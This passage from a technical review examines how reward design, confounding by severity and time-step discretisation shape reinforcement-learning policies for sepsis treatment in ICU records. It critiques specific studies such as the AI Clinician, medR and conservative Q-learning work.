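Other designers use early-warning scores, which hospitals developed to spot deteriorating patients on ordinary wards. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a reward based on NEWS2. This score adds up points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and consciousness, and for needing extra oxygen. It ranges from 0, when all readings are normal, to 20. The reward is $-\text{NEWS2}/20$ at each step except the last, when it depends on the patient's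 outcome instead. A patient whose score stays at 8 loses 0.4 points per step, or 2.4 over six steps and 7.2 over 18. The gap between the final rewards for survival and death has to be larger than such differences, or a quick death would score better than a slow recovery.

*TECM* (2025) argues that sepsis patients differ so much that general scores, such as SOFA and the original early-warning score, are of limited use for judging treatment.

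### Rewarding a lower predicted risk of death

Designers can avoid choosing weights for each measurement by training a model to predict death from all of them and rewarding any fall in the prediction. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a neural network trained on the patient's current readings. If $f$ is the predicted probability of death before the step and $f'$ the probability after it, the reward is the fall in the log-odds:

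$$r = \log\frac{f}{1-f} - \log\frac{f'}{1-f'}$$

A fall in predicted risk of death from 20% to 10% earns a reward of 0.81. Peng and colleagues chose log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly narrow range. They gave no separate reward for survival because they could not have evaluated their policies reliably with one. They state that their objective is a low predicted risk rather than survival.

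The logarithm changes which treatment scores best. Suppose that treatment Y leaves every patient with a 20% predicted risk of death, while treatment X leaves half of them at 1% and half at 60%. Average predicted mortality is 20% with Y and 30.5% with X. But X scores about 0.7 points higher per patient, because the log-odds reward gives great weight to reducing a low risk to a very low one.

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) rewarded the fall in the probability itself, so Y would get the larger reward. They also kept a final reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. Their predictor was better than SOFA at separating patients who died from those who survived. It relied most on consciousness, two blood tests of kidney and liver function, and lactate.

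However, a measurement can predict death accurately even if changing it doesn't help the patient. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, used a model to find the measurements most closely tied to death. The model identified the oxygen pressure in the blood and the time blood takes to clot, and they built both into a reward. Clotting slows when the liver is failing, but correcting the clotting time would not cure the liver.

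### A bonus that cancels itself out

There is a way to give an algorithm hints during the stay without changing which policy is best. Xu and colleagues credit it to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer gives every state a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising the state looks, and adds this term to the reward whenever the patient moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

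Over a stay of three steps with no discount, the added terms are:

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and last states cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This also holds with a discount, and the total over $T$ steps is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the record, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This term depends only on the patient's condition before the first decision, so it is the same for every treatment and cannot change how the treatments rank.

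In the earlier example, let the potential be 2 when MAP is at least 65 and 0 otherwise, and suppose the patient arrives with a MAP of 58. Treatment B earns 2 points in the step that raises the pressure and nothing for keeping it there. The final step, into survival or death, subtracts those 2 points. B is therefore worth 56 again, and A, at 60, is optimal.

Potential-based shaping keeps the added reward from favoring treatments that improve blood pressure but lower survival, but it adds no evidence about survival. The AI Clinician's algorithm finds the exact optimal policy for its table of probabilities, so shaping would not change its recommendations, including those based on eight cases. A neural network trained in small steps may reach a good policy sooner with shaping. To get firmer conclusions from the same patients, the designer has to let the measurements influence which treatment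 is best, and the conclusions are then partly about the measurements.

The guarantee also has conditions, and most published sepsis rewards break at least one of them.

- **The potential must be zero at the end.** Liu and colleagues gave their intermediate reward only for steps that did not end in discharge or death. Without a discount, these rewards add up to the predicted risk at the start minus the predicted risk at the last reading. A treatment that improves the last reading therefore earns extra, even if no more patients survive.
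- **The reward must be an exact difference in potential.** A cap on lactate changes breaks the rule, as does a penalty for low pressure that the patient never gets back on recovering. Leaving out $\gamma$ breaks it too, though with a discount factor of 0.99 only about 1% of the potential leaks through at each step.
- **The policy must really be optimal.** The theorem does not cover a network that stopped training early or learned from too few patients, and in those cases shaping can change the result.
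- **There must be a sound reward underneath.** Shaping preserves whatever the original reward made optimal. Peng and colleagues had no original reward, so their policy aims at the lowest log-odds of death at the end of the record. Riachi and colleagues had already warned that this reward does not meet the conditions for leaving the policy unchanged.

Xu and colleagues drop the survival reward on purpose. Their method, medR, has a large language model choose the important measurements and write several candidate reward functions, and clinicians check the choice of measurements. Each candidate has the form:

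$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1) - \Phi(s_t,t) - \lambda\,C(a_t)$$

The potential $\Phi$ is higher when the measurements are close to normal and recent, and it shrinks as the stay goes on. $C(a_t)$ is the penalty for the dose, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Penalizing the dose is sensible because a survival reward lets even a tiny estimated gain justify a vasopressor.

The algebra doesn't support Xu and colleagues' claim that the shrinking potential forces a policy to stabilise patients early. The potentials in the middle still cancel, so two stays with the same length, doses and final readings earn the same total reward whether the patient stabilised in the first hour or the last. This leaves the policy to maximise the patient's final condition, scaled down by the decay, minus the penalty for drugs. If the decay has brought the potential close to zero by the end of the stay, the highest-scoring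 policy gives almost no drugs. The training method that Xu and colleagues used for sepsis keeps the policy close to treatments in the records, which probably hides this flaw.

A study compared medR with simpler rewards on 7,501 sepsis patients and scored every policy with yet another reward, written by a different language model. The clinicians scored −54.5, a policy trained on survival alone −45.3, one trained on SOFA alone −13.1 and medR −12.4. The plain SOFA reward therefore achieves most of the apparent gain over clinicians, and the uncertainty ranges for SOFA and medR overlap. The scores show how much of a language model's reward each policy would collect, not how many patients would live.

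### How far the policy moves when the reward changes

Drudi and colleagues built two models from 20,496 intensive-care stays in MIMIC, following the AI Clinician's method closely. Only the reward differed. For patients whose MAP was below 65, the two policies recommended:

| Treatment for four hours | Survival reward only | Survival plus MAP penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Vasopressor, 0.08–0.20 µg/kg/min | 39.2% | 13.7% |
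| Vasopressor, 0.20–0.45 µg/kg/min | 12.6% | 23.0% |
| Vasopressor, over 0.45 µg/kg/min | 8.6% | 13.7% |

With the penalty, the share of these patients on more than 0.20 µg/kg/min rises from about 21% to 37%. Drudi and colleagues conclude that aggressive doses may be desirable because the policy with the penalty had a higher estimated value, with a cautious lower estimate of 88.64 against 86.01 for the survival-only policy. The two figures come from different rewards, but the penalty can only lower a score, so it can't by itself explain the higher figure. However, the difference corresponds to only about 1.3 more survivors per hundred patients, and each estimate gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy being evaluated. This is weak evidence for recommending high doses of a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

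Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 21,189 stays. For each state, their algorithm selected the treatment with the highest expected return and rejected every treatment that was clearly worse. It rejected 69.9% of the doses that doctors had given when the reward counted only discharge or death, and 64.0% when the reward also counted the change in predicted risk. With the added reward, the average recommended fluid fell from 485 to 419 mL per four hours, and the policy recommended vasopressors less often in septic shock. Liu and colleagues suggest that the added reward may resemble what doctors are trying to achieve, but agreeing with doctors more often does not make a policy better for patients.

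Both studies added a short-term goal to a survival reward, but their policies changed vasopressor use in opposite directions. The choice of measurement may explain the difference. A vasopressor raises MAP within minutes, so a penalty for low MAP favours its use. The measurements that most influenced Liu and colleagues' predictor, such as consciousness and kidney function, respond more slowly, if at all.

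In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) tested a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the expected return of each treatment. They used the records of 7,956 patients and kept a fifth for testing. They compared their standard reward, the change in the log-odds of death within 30 days, with long-term rewards that combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay. The long-term rewards led to more frequent high doses of fluid, whatever weight they put on survival. With one weighting, the policy gave the maximum dose 40% of the time.

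The long-term policies also varied more between training runs that differed only in the network's random starting values. Their estimated values were nevertheless similar, so the estimates gave no reason to prefer one policy over another. One would expect this from a reward that carries so little information about each dose. The comparison is imperfect, because Lu and colleagues stopped training much earlier for the long-term rewards and used a different rule to choose among the runs.

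In all three studies, the policies with a short-term reward gave less fluid than those without one, at least in the patients for whom the researchers reported doses. This is surprising because the harms of excess fluid build up over days, so a reward based on later survival should discourage it more than one based on the next few hours. Perhaps the survival-only policies reflected noise, or a pattern in who received fluid that had little to do with the fluid's effect. Whatever the reason, the studies don't support the idea that a more distant goal automatically produces more far-sighted treatment.

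### Should a policy care about blood pressure at all?

Soon after the AI Clinician appeared, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that its reward ignored short-term goals, which doctors balance against long-term ones. They thought this kept the system from learning how fluid and vasopressors relate to MAP, so it could leave a patient in shock untreated or give vasopressors to someone with normal pressure. They built their own version from 5,366 patients and showed one for whom the policy recommended no treatment over a 15-hour period, even though the patient's MAP was below 65 for much of that time.

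Komorowski and colleagues agreed that avoiding low blood pressure matters but rejected the example. They replied that it showed a single patient and came from a different model, with one-hour steps and a different group of patients. The patient's doctors had themselves tolerated a MAP of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which is so unusual that something missing from the data probably explains it.

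Their main argument was that measurements can improve while survival worsens. The 2014 blood-pressure trial does not support this, but they also cited trials that targeted urine output and oxygen levels, and the oxygen example is much better. In 2000 the ARDS Network published a trial of ventilator settings for patients with severe lung injury. Larger breaths gave better oxygen levels in the first days, but more of the patients who received them died. An algorithm rewarded for oxygen levels would have chosen the larger breaths. Yu and Huang, who included oxygen pressure in a reward, acknowledge that the standard indicators reflect current practice and short-term effects, which may not correspond to survival.

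Jeter and colleagues are right that a survival-only policy can neglect blood pressure, but they overstate the reason. The AI Clinician's table records which states patients reached after each treatment, and mean arterial pressure is one of the measurements that define those states, so the model includes the link between dose and pressure. If low pressure leads to death in the records, low-pressure states also have low values, which favors treatments that avoid them. But the algorithm estimates those values from sparse and noisy outcomes, so the estimate for any particular state may not reflect the danger.

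The study by Drudi and colleagues applied a survival-only reward to thousands of stays, using the AI Clinician's design, so it is a better test than one patient. The resulting policy usually treated low blood pressure, though its doses may have been wrong. It withheld fluid from only 5.5% of patients with a MAP below 65 and put at least 60% of them on a vasopressor, whereas doctors had done so for about 33%.

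Whether the reward should include blood pressure depends on the range. Both sides agree that a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 45 mmHg can be harmful, and a penalty that starts well below any target under study would reflect that agreement. Between 60 and 85 mmHg, trials have found either no clear benefit from higher pressure or, in older patients, harm. A reward that rises with each extra mmHg in that range would treat higher pressure as better, which the best evidence contradicts.

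### Is the reward the main obstacle?

Xu and colleagues argue that reward design is the fundamental bottleneck for reinforcement learning in medicine. They reason that outcomes arrive late and are rare, that good treatment means more than survival, and that researchers cannot try out a reward on patients and correct it when the resulting policy works badly, as a robotics team could with a robot. Their paper cites *Reward the Reward Designer*, a 2025 workshop paper by Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, on the need to bring rewards closer to clinical goals.

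When a badly chosen bonus makes a robot do something absurd, its designer can see the problem and lower the bonus, but the designer of a sepsis policy sees only an estimated return, which the bonus itself helps to raise. Drudi and colleagues' two policies differed by 22 percentage points in how often they withheld fluid from patients with low blood pressure, and which policy would save more lives cannot be determined from the records.

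But policies also change a lot when the reward stays fixed. Excluding rare treatments more than halved how often the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors. Lu and colleagues got policies with clearly different vasopressor doses by changing only the network's random starting values. When they removed past treatment from the network's inputs, it recommended some vasopressor at every time point. A different reward would not have supplied the missing information about how much of the drug a patient had already received.

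## Why do learned policies sometimes withhold treatment from the sickest patients?

A learned policy can give advice that doctors would find alarming, even when its reward is survival alone. Gottesman and colleagues found in 2018 that such policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, whose organs were failing worst. Raghu and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2017 with a reward that combined SOFA, lactate and survival. Doctors often gave vasopressors to patients with SOFA scores above 15, out of a maximum of 24. According to Riachi and colleagues, the learned policy treated severe sepsis less aggressively. Raghu and colleagues cautioned against relying on it for these patients.

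A policy that gave very sick patients less fluid might be right, since the large trials found no clear benefit from giving more. But those trials compared more fluid with earlier vasopressors, so they don't support withholding both from a patient whose blood pressure stays low.

Raghu and colleagues blamed the small number of severe cases in their data. Gottesman and colleagues pointed out that nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so the records link treatment with death and show almost nothing about what happens without treatment. Riachi and colleagues added that a penalty for high SOFA scores makes the treated patients' returns even worse. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Gottesman and colleagues didn't use one.

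### Two hundred treated patients and twelve untreated

In a hypothetical state where several organs are failing, the records contain 200 patients who received fluid and a vasopressor, and 90 of them (45%) died. With +100 for survival, −100 for death and no discount, their mean return is 10. Another twelve patients in this state received neither treatment, and two of them died, which gives a mean return of about 67. The algorithm selects no treatment because 67 is higher than 10.

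Confounding by severity could produce this gap even if treatment saves lives. Suppose the state mixes two kinds of patient whom a doctor can tell apart at the bedside but whose recorded readings look the same:

| Patients | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 50 | 6 (12%) | 12 | 2 (17%) |
| Sicker | 150 | 84 (56%) | 0 | – |
| All | 200 | 90 (45%) | 12 | 2 (17%) |

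Among the less ill patients, those who received treatment died less often. The sicker patients all received treatment, so the records contain no untreated patients to compare them with. Suppose that 70% of the sicker patients would have died without treatment. Treating all 212 patients would then give a mean return of about 14, and treating none of them would give about −9. The algorithm's estimate for treatment is roughly right, but its estimate for no treatment is about 75 points too high because it comes entirely from the less ill patients.

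Patients whose doctors withdrew treatment would make withholding it look worse, because they would appear in the data as untreated deaths, but the AI Clinician's exclusion rule removes many of them.

Chance could also produce the gap. If untreated patients had the same 45% risk of death, a group of twelve would have two deaths or fewer about 4% of the time. In a model with 750 states and one such group in each, that would happen in about 32 states.

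The algorithm makes this worse by always taking the highest estimate. Suppose doctors gave each of 25 treatments to twelve patients in the same state, and all 25 treatments have a true value of 10. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 25 averages about 64. With only five treatments, the highest still averages about 43. The estimated value of a dose also depends on the highest estimate in the next state, so an inflated estimate in one state raises the estimates for the doses that lead to it.

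Small groups produce the most extreme averages, so a rare treatment often has the highest estimate. The rare choice is little or no treatment for the sickest patients and a vasopressor for those who are fairly well. This may be why the AI Clinician would have recommended vasopressors so much more often if Komorowski had not excluded rare treatments. It also means that a shortage of severe cases, which Raghu and colleagues suspected, can bias a policy towards undertreating them.

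A neural network can make the same mistake even when no patient survived by chance, because it estimates the return of every treatment in every state, including combinations that never occurred. Riachi and colleagues cite work by Fujimoto and colleagues in which such estimates were too high even when the records came from an optimal policy. In a very severe state, an untried treatment can rank first without a high estimate. If 60% of patients die after each recorded treatment, those treatments have a mean return of −20, so an untried treatment with an estimate of zero ranks above them.

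### What a minimum count would cure

With twelve untreated patients, the option of not treating passes the AI Clinician's filter, which dropped only treatments that occurred five times or fewer in a state. A minimum of 20 would exclude that option, and the policy would recommend treatment again, but only because the untreated group was small. Filtering by count does not check whether the treated and untreated patients were equally ill.

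Requiring a minimum number of patients per treatment works well against chance errors and limits the harm from picking the highest estimate. With 100 patients per treatment, the highest estimate among five equally good treatments would average about 22, compared with 43 when there are twelve patients each. But no minimum removes confounding. If a larger database held 20,000 treated and 1,200 untreated patients in the same proportions as the table, withholding treatment would easily meet the minimum and would still look 57 points better.

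Confounding may explain some of the large survival gain that the AI Clinician's model still predicted after Choudhary and colleagues raised the minimum to 20. Raising the minimum further would not remove the confounding.

### The patient left untreated for 15 hours

In the best-known example of withheld treatment, Jeter and colleagues re-created the AI Clinician, and their policy recommended no treatment for one patient through 15 hours of often low blood pressure. All 5,366 patients in their data had received both fluid and vasopressors at some point. They kept the 25 treatment combinations but used one-hour steps instead of four-hour steps, because a vasopressor acts almost at once and blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours. The best of the resulting policies had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a mortality of about 30%, compared with about 40% among the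 patients in the data.

Jeter and colleagues blamed the missing treatment partly on importance sampling, the method that Komorowski and colleagues used to estimate a policy's value from the records. This method gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy advises. A policy that withholds treatment from dying patients is therefore penalised little for their deaths, because their doctors did treat them. Jeter and colleagues also argued that this leads the AI Clinician to learn to avoid treatment, but policy iteration, the algorithm that learns the policy, doesn't use these weights. Komorowski and colleagues used them afterwards to choose among 500 candidate policies. The weights could therefore favour a candidate that withholds treatment, but they can't explain why the algorithm produced one.

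In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues dismissed the case as one "cherry-picked" patient from a different model and criticised the choice of cohort. A study that includes only patients who received both drugs leaves out many cases in which doctors decided against starting a treatment, and whether to start one at all is among the hardest decisions in medicine.

The cohort may also have created a bias. When every patient in it needs the drugs at some point, many of the untreated hours come after recovery, and patients who have recovered tend to survive. If the state doesn't fully distinguish recovery from the onset of shock, withholding treatment will look good in both.

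The reply shows that this patient is not evidence about the AI Clinician's own recommendations, but it is less convincing in ruling out that the policy withholds treatment from the sickest patients. Komorowski and colleagues argued that a policy biased towards doing nothing would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. But a policy can raise the average dose by giving more to many moderately ill patients and still undertreat the few who are sickest. Comparing recommended and actual doses at each level of severity would be a better test than either the single patient or the overall average.

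### When intubation was the only choice

Gottesman and colleagues also found the opposite error in a policy they trained to decide only when to intubate (pass a tube into the windpipe so that a machine can support breathing). The policy recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did, because the algorithm was identifying patients who needed more care and assigning them the only treatment it had. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the options.

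Doctors intubate very sick patients, so confounding by severity alone should have made intubation look harmful. Something else must have outweighed this bias. Doctors may tend to start other treatments around the time they intubate, and the algorithm may have attributed the benefits of those treatments to intubation.

The same thing could happen with fluid and vasopressors, because sepsis policies usually leave out antibiotics and surgery. If patients who receive large amounts of fluid on the first day also tend to get the right antibiotic early, some of the antibiotic's benefit will count in favour of the fluid. Missing information can therefore push a policy towards too much treatment as well as too little, and the records alone are not enough to determine which error is larger.

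### Keeping the policy close to what doctors did

Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments with enough data behind them and policies that resemble what doctors already do. They want a tool that helps clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

Batch-constrained Q-learning applies this advice automatically. It estimates how likely doctors are to choose each treatment in a given state and excludes any treatment whose probability is below a set fraction of the most common treatment's probability. Xu and colleagues used it for their sepsis policies and describe it as a common safe method. In the example, there is one untreated patient for every 17 treated, so a threshold of one tenth would rule out withholding treatment. If doctors had left 60 patients untreated, the rule would allow it, even if those 60 were much healthier than the treated patients.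 The rule protects patients from harmful departures from usual practice, but it also excludes rare treatments that really are better.

Another approach starts from the doctors' behaviour and changes it gradually. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a neural network to imitate clinicians and then improved it in small steps inside a simulator built from MIMIC records. The simulator was less accurate for patients with low or high SOFA scores, so the researchers also tested combinations in which those patients got the clinicians' policy instead. The two estimates below both reweight the patient records, and the second also uses a model to reduce noise:

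| Low SOFA | Medium SOFA | High SOFA | Estimated value | Estimate with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Learned | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Learned | Learned | Clinicians' | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Clinicians' | Learned | Clinicians' | 12.1 | 12.8 |
| Clinicians' | Clinicians' | Clinicians' | 10.2 | 9.9 |

Using the clinicians' policy for the sickest patients raised two of the three estimates, one of them by only 0.3. The third, which came from a model alone, was practically the same for every combination. Raghu and colleagues report no uncertainty ranges for these figures, so they are weak evidence that the combined policy is better. Combining the policies avoids the most dangerous kind of advice, but it also means that the learned policy is no help with the patients who are most likely to die.

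A policy that stays close to doctors' decisions also copies those that were never meant to prolong life, such as stopping a vasopressor in a dying patient. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that standard measures of imitation cannot detect whether a policy follows clinical principles.

### Pessimistic estimates

Instead of banning rare treatments, a designer can lower their estimated values. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, describes conservative Q-learning as the current gold standard for safety among such methods. During training, it adds a penalty of this form to the network's prediction error:

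$$\alpha\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{doctor}})\Big]$$

When one treatment's estimate is well above the others in a state, the first term in the brackets is close to that estimate. The penalty is therefore large when some treatment has a much higher estimate than the one the doctor gave, and training lowers that estimate unless the data strongly support it. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Implicit Q-learning instead learns only from treatments that appear in the records, so it never needs an estimate for an untried one.

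A simple form of pessimism subtracts two standard errors from each estimate. In the example, this lowers the estimate for treatment from 10 to about −4 and the estimate for no treatment from 67 to about 24, so no treatment still has the higher estimate. With a hundred times as many patients, the deductions would be only a tenth as large. This kind of pessimism accounts for having few cases, but not for confounding, which doesn't depend on the number of cases.

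In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used conservative Q-learning on data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients to learn a policy for choosing drugs that prevent further clots. The reward combined disability after three months with a penalty for early deterioration. The learned policy appeared to outperform doctors by 0.0101. This gain was small, about 6% of one point on the disability scale, but chance would rarely produce it.

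Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment and subtracted the prediction from the reward. This changes every policy's true value by the same amount, so it should not remove a real advantage. The estimated gain fell to 0.0025, with an uncertainty range from −0.002 to 0.007. A small benefit is still possible, but most of the original gain apparently reflected how sick the patients were at the start. The original estimate had easily passed a common test for the influence of unrecorded factors. Rhee's model had only two decision steps and a patient state that barely changed between them, so it provides little evidence about sequences of doses. But the same kind of confounding is at least as likely in sepsis, where doctors adjust treatment to severity hour by hour.

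Wanjari tested a different penalty on MIMIC sepsis patients, adding it to implicit Q-learning. The penalty is based on how far each patient and treatment lie from the ten most similar cases in the records, and the closest 30% of cases receive none. Agreement with doctors fell from 68.7% to 64.2% overall but rose from 75.0% to 86.4% in the last few steps of each stay. Wanjari interprets this as improvement within safe limits, but the recommended doses of both drugs moved further from the doctors', and agreement near the end counts equally whether the patient went home or died.

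Distance is also an especially poor guide for the sickest patients. A patient with extreme readings is far from everyone else whatever treatment they receive, so the deduction may be nearly the same for every treatment, which would leave the ranking of treatments unchanged.

### Were the treated and untreated patients alike?

No learning method removes confounding by itself, so researchers need to know how much of it the data contain. Epidemiologists often start by checking whether patients who received different treatments had similar readings. If they didn't, the researchers use a model of how doctors choose treatments to give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their condition. If the model is right, the weighted groups should have similar readings.

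*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this check to the standard MIMIC sepsis data, with the same four-hour steps and 25 treatments as the AI Clinician. The groups still differed by more than the usual limit, although that limit comes from simpler studies and may not apply exactly here. In the test data, weighting stopped improving the comparison after the second step. There are 625 possible sequences of two treatments and 15,625 of three, so very few patients share a sequence, and a few of them can have very large weights.

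Two standard ways of controlling such weights seemed to restore the balance, but Spear and colleagues showed that at later steps both nearly reproduce the unweighted comparison, so the apparent balance there means little. They conclude that either the existing sepsis studies have a high risk of bias or the check isn't good enough for such long sequences. Either way, nobody has shown that differently treated patients in these data were comparable. Passing the check would be necessary for a fair comparison, but not sufficient.

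An analyst can also assume some confounding exists and ask how much would be needed to change the recommendation. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that assume a limit on the influence of unrecorded factors and produce a range of possible values for a policy instead of a single estimate.

In the example, 17% of the untreated patients died. Suppose the 200 treated patients would have died at no more than twice that rate without treatment. Treating nobody would then be worth between 35 and 67, which is still better than the 10 for treatment. If the limit is three times that rate, the range is 4 to 67, and the data no longer show which choice is better. Sicker patients could easily have three times the mortality of healthier ones, so a careful analyst would not recommend withholding treatment here. The limit has to come from medical judgement because it can't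 be estimated from the records.

### Do the recorded doses help predict what happens next?

All these methods assume that different doses led to measurably different results. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested this in *How Consistent are Clinicians?* on 33,779 patients from MIMIC and a second American database. They trained neural networks to predict how three measures of severity, including SOFA, would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some networks received both the patient's condition and the doses that doctors gave during that period, and others received only the condition.

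Including the doses made almost no difference to the accuracy of the predictions. In another test, the researchers gave trained networks doses of zero, or doses shuffled between cases, and the errors again changed little.

Park and colleagues had limited success predicting doctors' doses, especially of fluid. Doctors' choices varied, so uniform treatment of the same condition does not explain why the doses would add nothing to what the readings already show. The variation apparently had little effect on the patient's course. Park and colleagues suggest that a range of doses may work about equally well for a given patient, which fits the fluid trials, in which quite different strategies led to similar survival.

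The result is preliminary and doesn't show that treatment is useless. The networks may have used the dose data poorly, and the method for filling in missing readings may have hidden real variation. Confounding could also mask a benefit. If sicker patients receive more vasopressor and the drug brings them back to the average course, the dose will appear to have no effect. Most of the two million hourly steps probably came from patients in no immediate danger, so an effect confined to a few critical hours could disappear in the average. Park and colleagues suggest training future models only on the most important decision points.

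If ordinary differences in dose matter little, a large estimated gap between two plausible treatments is more likely to come from chance or confounding than from the drugs. Withholding both treatments from a patient in shock goes beyond an ordinary difference in dose, and doctors do it so rarely that the records contain very little evidence of how harmful it would be.

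## How does cutting the record into time steps and patient states change what is learned?

Even with a sound reward, an algorithm can credit that reward to the wrong decision. To learn the effect of a dose, it needs data on the patient's condition when the doctor chose that dose. This is hard to establish from hospital records because staff take readings at irregular times and doctors change doses whenever they see a need. Most sepsis studies follow the AI Clinician and reduce these records to one patient summary and one treatment for every four hours.

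### One window, from 08:00 to noon

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues described how such a summary can hide the reason for a treatment. Suppose a patient's MAP, read every half hour from 08:00, is 70, 68, 54, 50, 66, 72, 74 and 74. At 09:35, just after the reading of 50, a doctor starts norepinephrine at 0.3 µg/kg/min. Twenty minutes later the doctor lowers the dose to 0.05 and leaves it there until noon. The average MAP for the window is 66, just above the usual target. Under the AI Clinician's method, the recorded treatment is the highest vasopressor dose in the window, 0.3.

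The algorithm therefore receives a case in which a patient with normal blood pressure got a large dose of vasopressor. If she survives, her 100 points count in favour of giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. A policy that prescribed the recorded dose for the full four hours would also give about six times as much of the drug as the doctor did.

The same mistake can erase a drug's benefit across a whole group. Suppose that 200 patients have a sudden fall in pressure early in the window. Doctors pick 100 of them at random for norepinephrine and give the other 100 only fluid. The table sorts them by their average pressure over the window:

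| Average pressure in the window | Norepinephrine | Deaths | Fluid only | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70 | 7 (10%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Low | 30 | 18 (60%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| All | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

Norepinephrine saves 15 patients in every hundred because it restores normal pressure in 30 more of them than fluid does. But an algorithm that uses the window's average pressure as the state compares the two treatments only among patients with similar average pressure, and those patients die at the same rate on either treatment. The drug appears to do nothing because its effect is already part of the state. If the patients whose pressure stayed low on norepinephrine were sicker than those whose pressure stayed low on fluid, the drug would even look harmful.

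### A shift of one step

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) warn in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* of a significant risk of look-ahead bias when researchers summarise the readings and the treatment over the same window. The doctor chose the treatment partway through the window, so the state can include readings taken after that choice.

The correction pairs each treatment with the summary of the window before it. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use this corrected order. If $t_k$ is the time at which window $k$ begins, the state $s_k$ and the action $a_k$ come from these periods:

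$$s_k:\ [t_k,\,t_{k+1}) \qquad\qquad a_k:\ [t_{k+1},\,t_{k+2})$$

In the flawed version, the patient's state and the dose both come from the same time window. Such a policy could not work as intended at the bedside, because it learned its doses from summaries that ran until noon, while at 08:00 only the readings up to 08:00 are available.

Another fix was used in 2020 by Lu and colleagues, who ended a window whenever a doctor gave a treatment partway through it and moved all later readings into the next window. In the example, the first window would end at 09:35 and include the fall in pressure, while the recovery would go into the next window. Lu and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning researchers rarely do this, although it is necessary to keep a treatment's effects out of the state that supposedly led to it.

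### What the shift leaves wrong

Moving the state back by one window keeps the drug's effect out of the state, but also removes the event that prompted the treatment. Suppose the patient's average MAP between 04:00 and 08:00 was 71. The shifted record shows a MAP of 71, then norepinephrine, then an average MAP of 66, as if the drug had lowered her pressure.

Frost and colleagues measured how common such reversals are among 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin in a newer version of MIMIC. They looked at cases in which an abnormal glucose reading preceded a matching change in dose. In more than 70% of these cases, the reading and the response fell in the same window, so in the shifted record the abnormal reading appears to result from the new dose. The share grew as the windows got wider. Doctors typically responded to high glucose within 14 minutes, and two events 14 minutes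 apart fall in the same one-hour window about 77% of the time and the same four-hour window about 94% of the time. The figures would be similar for vasopressors if doctors respond as quickly to falling blood pressure.

A shifted record can therefore still be confounded by severity. The doctor saw a pressure of 50, but the algorithm has only the earlier 71. If doctors start vasopressors mainly when pressure falls within the window, treated patients will do worse than untreated patients with the same recorded state, and the drug will appear to be the cause.

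Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, showed that this kind of error can reverse the apparent effect of an action. They simulated a quantity that moves like a weight on a spring, with a known response to each action, and made actions more likely when recent readings were low. They then averaged the readings over windows of different widths and estimated the effect of the action from each version. With windows of 20 or 25 of the original time steps, the estimate had the wrong sign. A model that used the exact times got it right. When the actions did not depend on the readings, every version gave accurate estimates, so the error came from averaging away information that had influenced the choice of action. Doctors' decisions also depend on recent readings, so the same error could occur with patient records, although patients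 are far more complicated than this simulation.

### Are shorter steps better?

Shorter time steps make the recorded state more current when a treatment decision is made and let a policy react sooner. If the next step starts at noon, a patient whose blood pressure collapses at 09:00 gets new advice too late. But shorter steps also spread the same number of deaths and survivals over more decisions, which makes the effect of each dose harder to estimate.

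The choice of time steps and patient states affects the recommendations. When Lu and colleagues replaced one-hour steps with four-hour steps, their network recommended a vasopressor 40% more often and fluid alone 34% less often. With a slightly different network for summarising each patient's history, the longer steps instead increased fluid use by 20% and more than doubled the use of the highest fluid dose. The researchers had no medical or statistical reason to prefer either network.

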